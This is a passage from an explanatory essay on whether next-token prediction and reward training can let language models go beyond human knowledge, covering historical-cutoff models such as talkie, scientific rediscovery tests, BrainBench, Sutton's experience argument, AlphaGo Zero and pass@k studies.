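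*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. At each chosen position in a text, the model wrote eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. Each prediction earned a reward of 1 if it matched the actual continuation and 0 otherwise, and training made the successful chains more probable. The texts were 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, and the researchers skipped positions where the next token was obvious.

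They started from a model with 14 billion parameters that had already learned to write long chains of thought. Its accuracy at predicting the next token in problems outside the training set changed as follows:

| Difficulty of the token | Original model, predicting at once | Original model, thinking first | Trained model, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Medium | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
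| Hard | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

Thinking before predicting helped only after further training. The original model had learned to solve problems, but it was almost useless at guessing the next word of someone else's solution. Once it had trained for that task, thinking first added three to four percentage points, enough to match a 32-billion-parameter model that predicted immediately, but the model had to write a whole chain of thought to predict a single token.

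This reward differs from the usual loss because a model gets the most reward by always predicting the most likely token, even if people write that token only half the time. Dong and colleagues therefore show that thinking can improve a model's top guess, but not that it makes the full set of probabilities more accurate.

*RLP* (2025) uses a reward closer to the loss. It compares the probability of the actual next token with and without the thought. If the next token is "elevated" and a thought about liver disease raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is one bit. If a thought halves the probability, the reward is minus one bit. This gives a reward at every position in any text, without requiring an exact match. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the whole next segment of a text and uses the actual segment as the standard.

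Thinking can reduce the divergence part of the loss but not the entropy of the data. It can therefore help most where the preceding text determines what comes next but a model that predicts without thinking gets it wrong, as in a mathematical solution. The results from Dong and colleagues come only from mathematical text, so thinking might help less with ordinary prose.

The trained model also answered questions more accurately. When both models wrote chains of thought, it scored 71.1% on the broad exam MMLU-Pro, and the original scored 68.9%. When the researchers instead continued ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical texts, accuracy on a set of difficult questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. The original model had learned to reason from another model that had received reward training, so we can't infer from these figures what prediction alone would have produced.

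### Can computation improve inference about the source?

In one example from Dong and colleagues, a model reasons about how a lesson on vectors continues after the words "we can go over some". It lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possibilities, and draws on what educational texts usually do after they explain a formula. It uses the extra time to work out what kind of text this is. Could a model with far more time learn more about a writer than any human reader could?

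With unlimited computation, next-token prediction could produce abilities beyond the human demonstrations in its training data. The predictor would calculate the exact posterior probability of each possible source of the text, using regularities from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Finzi and colleagues discuss an example from Sutskever in which the last page of a murder mystery is about to name the killer. The author chose the killer first and then invented the clues, but the predictor has to infer the killer from the clues.

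Researchers measured how much computation such backward reasoning takes by hiding some of the starting cells of a cellular automaton. The model saw the other cells and had to predict the row four steps later, which it could do well only by working out the hidden cells. It eventually reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. We would expect this if the model tried every combination, since each extra cell doubles the number of possibilities, giving about a billion for thirty hidden cells.

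A second experiment used a much easier task. The data were sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol determined the probabilities of the next. The model was given the probabilities for some symbols and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. It learned to use the given probabilities and to estimate the missing ones, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. Each new symbol slightly improves the estimate in this task, whereas a nearly correct guess about the hidden cells in the first experiment may be of little use.

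Identifying one author among a billion also takes about 30 bits, but the author's spelling, vocabulary and mistakes each provide some of those bits, so the problem looks more like the second experiment than the first. More computation should gradually improve estimates of who is writing and what they know. I expect a model with enough time to beat human readers at this, but the experiments described here do not test it. They measure the recovery of hidden variables in artificial data and small gains in predicting mathematical text.

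Better inference about the source does not always produce better answers. In the quiz with experts and novices, the ideal predictor answered worse after seeing two mistakes because it had correctly inferred that a novice was writing. Extra computation improves the answer when the writer knew the truth and is about to report it, as with the murderer's name or a blood test result.

A reward for prediction can discourage correct reasoning when the training text is wrong. Suppose six in ten texts name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the rest name Canberra, and a model predicts exactly these proportions. The model then writes a thought that correctly concludes that the capital is Canberra, which changes its probabilities to 0.9 for Canberra and 0.1 for Sydney. Under the method in *RLP*, the reward for this thought is 1.2 bits on the texts that name Canberra and −2.6 bits on those that name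 Sydney. The average is −1.1 bits, so training would make the correct thought less likely.

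## Tests whose answers are not in the training text

A high exam score is weak evidence of ability if the model may have been trained on the answers. Most benchmarks are public, and people post the questions and solutions online, so web text is likely to contain some of them. Developers can search for exact copies, but they can miss paraphrases and solutions to nearly identical problems. A new exam avoids this problem, but the people who write it usually know the answers. Testing whether a model can go beyond human knowledge requires questions whose answers nobody knew when people wrote the training text.

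One way to test a model on answers outside its training text is to pick a past date and ask about what people found out afterwards. The easiest version is to tell a modern model to ignore what it learned about later events. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. But the later knowledge is still in the model's parameters and can affect its answers. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites famous discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms. A model trained on text about a discovery may still recognize it in the new wording.

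Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Language Model from 1913* that when a modern model appears to predict an event, it may be repeating what it memorized from text written afterwards. They argue that the cleanest solution is to train a new model from scratch on old text alone.

### A model that stops at 1930

The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They released both the base model and a chat version, which they made by fine-tuning the base model on material such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, then training it further with Anthropic's Claude as the judge of its replies. The base model is the better test of next-token prediction because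 the chat version also learned from a modern model's preferences.

Researchers tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Each prompt contained a few example programs, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Allowing 100 attempts is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a problem at least once 63% of the time if the attempts were independent.

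The models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. The best solution was for a cipher that replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet. Given the program for encoding, talkie wrote the program for decoding by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood inverse functions. But with 100 attempts, a model that copies the example and makes small random changes might also produce the minus sign. Either way, the model recombined material from the prompt and did not have to invent a method.

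To find out how much of talkie's weakness comes from its old text, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin scored higher on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

The researchers suspect that subject matter and scanning errors explain much of the rest. In other experiments, a model trained on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

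The wording of a test matters too. Luo and colleagues trained their own model, TypewriterLM, with seven billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They compared it with other base models on a test of everyday common sense, in which the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. They first removed questions on modern topics, and then rewrote some of the remaining ones in older prose. The percentages of correct answers were:

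| Model | Questions without modern topics | Questions rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Older wording helped TypewriterLM and hurt the two modern models, so an ordinary benchmark partly measures how familiar a model is with the benchmark's style. But the modern Qwen model still scored highest in both columns, even though it has less than a third of talkie's parameters.

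Talkie is also weak on its own period. Luo and colleagues asked the historical models about events from before their cutoffs. Talkie's chat version gave both the right year and correct further information for 34.5% of the events. Its base model did so for 2.9%, perhaps partly because base models are bad at following questions. The better of TypewriterLM's chat versions did so for 6.2%. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, Talkie's base model was the best at assigning high probabilities to authentic historical answers. But when the models had to write answers themselves, it scored 20.3 for knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

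A model that can't recall most of what is in its books will probably fail to discover anything new, whatever the limits of next-token prediction, so Talkie's failures are mostly evidence about small models and poor data. A larger model would give a better test. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September it was still listed on their website as in training. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

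### What surprise at later events measures

Levine and colleagues also tested how well talkie predicts descriptions of events later than its training text. They gave the model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated its surprise in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

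Luo and colleagues used a similar collection of events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether descriptions of later events are inherently less predictable. Surprise rose for three historical models around their training cutoffs but stayed almost flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model. The rise therefore comes mainly from what was missing from the historical models' training text.

Experiments with a Chinese model show how closely a model's surprise depends on its training sources. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a base model with almost a billion parameters on classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then tested it on year-by-year histories compiled after that date. Relative to a modern model, its surprise per character was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the rise was gradual and started before the intended cutoff. Liu links this to the court chronicles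 that dominate the Qing-dynasty training text, because those chronicles end in 1820. Liu then trained three smaller models on text with different cutoffs. Adding later court records to the pre-1840 text reduced the increase from 33% to 16%, and the results with and without these records began to differ in the 1820s, where the records begin.

These results do not measure foresight, because some of talkie's surprise comes from events that nobody in 1930 could have predicted, such as the date of a later earthquake. The curve does not separate this part from the surprise a better predictor could have avoided. Comparing talkie's surprise with the forecasts of people in 1930 would be more informative, as would comparing larger and smaller models with the same cutoff. Levine and colleagues plan to study how forecasting improves with model size.

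The chat version's predictions are not encouraging. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model described a 2026 in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. The answer resembles a Victorian writer's predictions, as we would expect if the model is predicting how people wrote about the distant future. When asked about a second world war, it called one unlikely but warned of possible conflict between China and Japan, much as many people in 1930 would have.

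Adam Mastroianni, a psychologist who writes the newsletter Experimental History, gives a more extreme example, quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. He writes that an AI trained on all the knowledge of ancient Greece would explain, if asked about landing on the moon, that the moon is a god. This fairly describes a predictor that gives the most common answer. But the philosopher Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth, so the data would also have contained a better answer, though not a spacecraft.

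### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie's training text included some information from after its intended cutoff date. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had filtered the training text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but later writing can still get through if a library records the wrong date for a modern book, or if a new edition of an old book includes a recent introduction or footnotes.

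TypewriterLM had learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to their sources. Library records for journals and other series sometimes gave only the year the series began, so later volumes of series that started before 1913 had passed the filter. Such leaks were rare. Under the looser of two marking standards, talkie's chat version showed knowledge of about nine of 1,025 later events (0.9%). But the models also failed to recall most earlier events, so their training text may have contained more about later events than these figures suggest.

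A model can seem to predict later developments when text about them has leaked into its training data. In Liu's first attempt to train a model on pre-1840 text, a program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557, and so included his collected works. The resulting model correctly explained that "fire-wheel carriage", an unfamiliar nineteenth-century term, meant what people now call a train. The model trained on the cleaned data could only guess from the name that the carriage had the force of fire.

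Liu's cleaned data still contained later material. The cleaning program deleted passages with certain names and dates, so Liu searched for other signs of later writing. The search found at least four whole books apparently from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the trained model had revealed this contamination. A few later books have little effect on an average over thousands of events, but one passage explaining a discovery could invalidate a test of whether the model can make that discovery itself.

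### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915. In a 2025 essay, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a similar test using a recent discovery that the model should not yet know about. He wanted to see whether the model would ask the right questions, which he considers more important for science than answering other people's. In *The Einstein Test* (2026), Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues also propose rediscovering known breakthroughs as a test of transformative science, but they deliberately leave out the technical specifications.

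Hassabis's test doesn't work for talkie, because general relativity was famous long before the model's 1931 cutoff. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions and ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and a 1942 patent for photocopying, but they report no attempts at these. TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, a three-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900, have cutoffs early enough for the relativity test, but both are weaker than talkie on the common-sense test and at recalling events. If a model cannot explain the physics in its training text, its failure to extend that physics shows little about next-token prediction.

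The choice of training text also determines what the test measures. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on these papers would start with one of general relativity's main assumptions, while a model trained only on text up to 1904 would have to find it. Einstein wrote the papers in German, and almost 98% of TypewriterLM's English training text comes from books in Harvard's library, so a similar model might not have been trained on them.

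Deriving a theory from its assumptions may be much easier than thinking of the assumptions. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy argues that language models can't think of them. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that a model learns by correcting errors in its predictions, and Newton's physics matched the observations so well that there was almost no error to learn from.

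Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, so the theory did have some measured error. Einstein also had a reason to replace it that did not depend on measurements: Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A model could in principle detect such a contradiction in its text while reasoning, even if the contradiction had no noticeable effect on its training loss. But Zahavy may be right that next-token prediction usually doesn't teach a model to look for contradictions and resolve them.

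*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related argument about Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit. Planck assumed that energy comes in separate amounts proportional to the frequency, an assumption with no place in the older theory. According to the paper, scientists can correct for a small discrepancy, but an unlimited one forces them to change their axioms. But Planck first found a formula that fitted the measurements, which is the kind of pattern-finding that predictors do well, and then looked for assumptions that would produce it.

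In Einstein's case, too, recombining old ideas is hard to separate from creating a new one. The mathematics of curved spaces already existed, and his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, directed him to it. Einstein's new idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time. A model could combine the physics and the mathematics in many ways, nearly all of them useless, so it would also need a way to recognize the right combination.

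### A proposed limit on discovery

A mathematical argument tries to show that such discoveries are nearly impossible for a predictor. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) considers every statement that does not appear in the training data and asks how often a model will produce a true one. Let f(s) be the probability that the model produces the statement s, and P(s is true | data) the probability that s is true given everything in the data. The expected probability that the model produces a new truth is then

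Σ f(s) × P(s is true | data) ≤ the largest P(s is true | data) for any unseen statement.

The inequality holds because the left side is a weighted average, with weights that add up to at most one. If no unseen statement has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being true given the data, a model can't produce new truths more often than one time in a million.

The paper assumes that true statements are very rare among unseen ones and that the data do not strongly favour any unseen statement over the others. Under these assumptions, the limit is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m measures how rare the true statements are. But the second assumption is clearly false for some statements. The product of two eight-digit numbers may never have appeared in any text, but the rules of multiplication make the correct answer certain. If the set includes one such statement, the limit rises to 100%.

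The argument therefore depends on whether scientific discoveries resemble multiplication or guessing. The paper treats them as partly systematic and partly arbitrary, because scientists often start from a plausible guess. But a guess is plausible because the evidence favours it over the alternatives. If the evidence available in 1911 made general relativity 1% likely, the limit would be at least 1%.

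### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can also test models on discoveries made after the models' training. BrainBench, a test that Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, uses summaries of recent neuroscience studies. Each question pairs a real summary with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result, and the participant has to choose the real one. For example, the original might report that a drug increased activity in a brain region, while the altered version reports a decrease.

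Of the two versions of each summary, a model's answer was the one whose tokens it predicted better on average, so the test uses next-token prediction directly. The models averaged about 81% correct, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscience experts. Base models did better than models trained further as chatbots. Tests for memorization found no sign that the summaries were in the training data.

This is some of the best evidence that prediction alone can exceed the typical expert at a scientific task. When the researchers showed the models only the sentences containing the results, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the models also used the background and methods. In a follow-up, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained from scratch on neuroscience papers roughly matched the human experts. A network this small may have learned which findings tend to go with which methods and brain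 regions across thousands of papers, more than any one neuroscientist could read, but it is unlikely to have a deep theory of the brain. Knowing these associations would still be useful, and it is close to the breadth that lets a model outscore several specialists on a test covering all their fields.

Choosing between two results is also much easier than designing the study. Scientists had already chosen the question, planned the experiment and written down both possible outcomes, so the participant only had to pick one.

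Forecasting world events also means answering a question that someone else has posed. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues tested a system built on GPT-4 that searched for news and then estimated probabilities. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.179, worse than the 0.149 scored by the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites. Current models are far more capable, so this result is little evidence of how they would compare with people today. It is also little evidence about next-token prediction, because GPT-4 had received further training and the system could read recent news.

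### Proposing the next idea

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) tested whether models could come up with the main ideas of later research papers. A model would almost never produce a particular paper's idea without help, so they measured how much help it needed. Their method resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the unknown idea and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has read a summary of the paper, picks the right answers. An answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, the same formula used for the surprise at a token.

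Suppose the model's first question is about the field, and it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to language processing, 0.30 to computer vision and 0.25 to robotics. An answer of computer vision provides 1.74 bits of help. In the researchers' illustration, three answers totaling 7.38 bits lead the model to the idea of a well-known image-recognition network. If the model instead sampled the answers from its own probabilities, it would follow the same path about once in 167 attempts. More generally, if a model reaches an idea with K bits of help, its probability of finding the idea alone is at least 2⁻ᴷ. The probability may be higher because other questions could lead to the same idea.

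The test used 87 popular deep learning papers from May to September 2026. A third model judged whether each proposed idea had the same central object and defining mechanism as the original. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did best, with a median score of 69.9 bits, where lower is better. Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the start lowered the median to 55.8 bits. These figures imply only that the probability is at least about one in 10²¹ for Fable 5.1 and one in 6 × 10¹⁶ for the combination.

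The models may still have good ideas despite such tiny numbers. There are so many possible research ideas that even a researcher with excellent ones would be unlikely to hit on a particular stranger's idea. Wen and colleagues therefore use the cost to compare models, not as a threshold for doing research independently. To compare the models with people, researchers would have to play the same game.

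The results are also better evidence of recombination than of new concepts. The opening questions lead the model through a fixed list of 3,035 deep learning topics and 11 kinds of contribution, so the method best suits ideas that fit existing categories. A proposal could also pass without including every detail of the original. One passed for describing a shared, organized collection of skills for AI systems, although it left out that the original made its skills from public code.

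Some leakage is possible here too. The researchers screened out papers whose titles suggested the models had memorized them, but a model could have read about an idea under another name, in an earlier blog post or a talk. None of the five models was a base model, and the researchers found that further training can substantially reduce the number of bits a model needs. The results therefore describe what prediction and later training achieve together.

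## What learning from consequences adds

If a model comes up with the idea behind a research paper, the idea still has to be tested. Scientists do this by running experiments, and some AI researchers think text cannot replace this step. They think AI systems will go far beyond people only if the systems act and learn from the results.

### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, give the best-known statement of this position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people already understand, so human text cannot contain them.

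"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses historical examples to show how training on human reasoning can limit a system. A system trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by making predictions, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. According to the paper, a system that never does this, however capable, would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

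Sutton made a second argument in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. A training text shows what a person did in some situation, and next-token prediction trains the model to predict that action. Nothing in this process defines a better or worse action, so the model has no goal and no way to discover that the person was wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward, so the learner can check its beliefs against the reward it receives.

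The source of the reward matters too. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, a model can only learn to write recipes that the expert expects to like. If people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the model can discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward grounded. By their argument, a chatbot trained on human ratings of its replies is still limited by human judgment.

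Text records the outcomes of events as well as human behaviour. Medical reports include test results, and the models that outscored neuroscientists at recognizing real findings had learned from text about what happened in experiments. But text reports the outcomes only of things people have tried, so a model that thinks of a new drug has no report of that drug's effects to learn from.

Patel also disputed the claim about goals, saying that a language model's goal is to predict the next token and that training corrects it whenever its prediction is wrong. Sutton replied that this is not a real goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. He also pointed out that a model in use does not learn from an unexpected reply. Patel answered that models do change course within a conversation, for example by abandoning a failed approach to a mathematics problem. Such changes are lost when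 the conversation ends, so they do not answer Sutton's objection about lasting learning.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so no system can learn everything about it in advance.

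### When a predictor starts to act

Even perfect demonstrations can mislead a model that has to make its own choices. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Shaking the foundations*, using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the training records, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on these records does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Because every box opened in the records contained a prize, the model then predicts with certainty that it will find one, although the actual chance is 50%.

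They also describe five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best, plays it 60% of the time and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model trained on the expert's games has no idea which machine is best and happens to play machine 3. An expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, so if the model treats its own choice like an expert's, it multiplies by six the odds that machine 3 is best.

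A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so a loss on machine 3 should divide the odds that it is the best by three. The two updates together still double those odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 each time it plays that machine and loses.

| What has happened | Probability that machine 3 is best, if the model treats its choice as an expert's | Correct probability |
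|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| The model has chosen machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| It has then lost | 33% | 8% |
| It has won instead | 82% | 43% |

Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs. In the first, the model played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. It found the best machine in the second run but settled on a bad one again in the third.

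The remedy is to update only on the wins and losses and to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which provide no evidence about anything that came before them. With this change, the model ended up playing the best machine most of the time in all three runs. The same rule applies to the earlier quiz, in which a predictor answered worse after its own mistakes. A language model should learn about the user from the user's words, without treating words it chose itself as evidence about their author.

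One way to train a model to follow this rule is to let it act, then ask an expert who knows the hidden facts what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the model's own action stays in the record. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently. Learning the rule from recordings alone was still an open problem in 2021.

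A model can also learn from records of its own play. In those records, it chose machines without knowing which was best, so machine 3 wins only as often as it does for someone who picks it blindly.

The problem is often small in practice. If the best machine is visibly labeled, the model's own choice gives it no new information. Ortega and colleagues expect the largest errors when the text leaves important facts about the situation unclear and the model cannot gather more information.

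### Go with and without human games

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison between learning from imitation and learning from experience. In 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in strong human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program played better, overtaking it within a day of training.

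The third premise of the human-ceiling argument links matching human moves closely to playing at a human level, but this result shows that the two can differ widely. A network has to reproduce human mistakes to match human moves. The self-taught program predicted human moves somewhat less accurately where it had found better ones.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict moves chosen by the program's own search rather than by humans. At each turn, the program searched ahead, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. The search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so learning to predict them improved the network, which then guided a better search. The loss for moves was the same cross-entropy that language models use, so training by prediction did not limit the program to human play. The program could go beyond human play because the search it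 learned from kept improving and the final scores showed who had won.

The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then also learned from results. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, so starting with human data did not stop it from surpassing people. Sutton nevertheless points to its successor AlphaZero, which also mastered chess, as evidence that dropping human knowledge makes a system better.

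Go is also a favourable case for learning from scratch. A program can play millions of games against itself, the rules are exact, and every game has a winner. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves. If a correct answer takes 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, a model choosing tokens at random would produce that answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward to learn from.

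### Prediction as a starting point

Patel's main reply to Sutton was that prediction gives a model a starting point from which it gets some answers right, and training can then reward those answers. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem 1% of the time. In 16 attempts, it has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. Across thousands of such problems, it would produce plenty of successes for training to reward, whereas a random program would produce none.

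Silver and Sutton's own example supports this reply. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then learned from experience, generating 100 million more proofs by working with a system that checks them. It became the first program to reach the standard of a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton does not accept that language models are the right place to start. He says researchers could in principle begin with human knowledge and add more scalable methods later, but in practice they became attached to that knowledge and lost to people who relied on learning from experience. This is a historical pattern, and he admits that his explanation for it is speculative. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can work out the consequences of its assumptions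 by computation alone, whereas the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned by observation.

### Many attempts by the untrained model

If prediction supplies the first successes, reward training might only make those successes more frequent. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

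In a more controlled experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The percentages solved were:

| Reward training | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
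| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of reward-trained models come from the base model and remain within its limits. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the reward-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the reward-trained model solved 20, but one of those 20 was a problem the original had not solved. The original model in that comparison had already been trained to follow instructions, so it was not a pure next-token predictor.

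By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from a teacher model can add ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

### What pass@k can show

A lucky guess can make a model look capable. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. With that many attempts, a program that picked at random from the thousand possible answers would be right at least once on 64% of the problems. The researchers therefore removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read its solutions to the hardest of the remaining problems it had solved. They could reach a clear judgment on six of these problems, and found valid reasoning for five. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results, but the sample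 is small.

Pass@k also hides large improvements. If a model's chance of solving a problem is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that a test has only two problems, and that reward training greatly improves the model on problem A but makes it worse on problem B:

| | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
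|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0.1% | 92% | 23% |
| Average | 3% | 45% | 96% | 61% |

The improvement on A doesn't show at 256 attempts because the model was already almost certain to solve A at least once. The whole change at 256 attempts comes from B, where the success rate on a single attempt fell by less than one percentage point.

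*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 usually falls because reward training continues on problems the model can already solve. Pass@256 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Reward training typically samples eight or 16 answers to each problem. A model that gets one in eight right already has a negligible chance of failing 256 times in a row, so more training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied and reduce its chances on other problems. In the paper's experiment, extending training from 5 passes through the problems to 20 raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Because a loss of variety can lower pass@256, a fall in the score does not prove that the model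 learned nothing new.

A high pass@k also doesn't make a base model useful for the same tasks, especially when a task has several parts. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If reward training raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but only the reward-trained model could complete the task in a realistic number of attempts.

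### Problems the original model never solved

Other researchers have looked for problems that models can solve only after reward training. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia introduced ProRL, a method for much longer reward training. They reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve some tasks that the original model had failed at every attempt. The original model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the result does not compare reward training with prediction of human text alone.

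Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable early in reward training, although a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some problems could have seemed newly solvable by chance. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 without any reward training. Giving the base model a second round of attempts would show how many of these apparent gains to expect from chance.

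Another of their results is harder to explain by chance. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight training attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on problems it sometimes solved lowered pass@256, and the drop was larger when the model solved those problems more often.

A model does not always learn from its failures. GRPO favours answers that score above their group's average, so if every answer in a group is wrong, every score equals the average and the update from that problem is zero. Training can instead lower the probability of every wrong answer. This leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet tried, but does not identify which of them is right.

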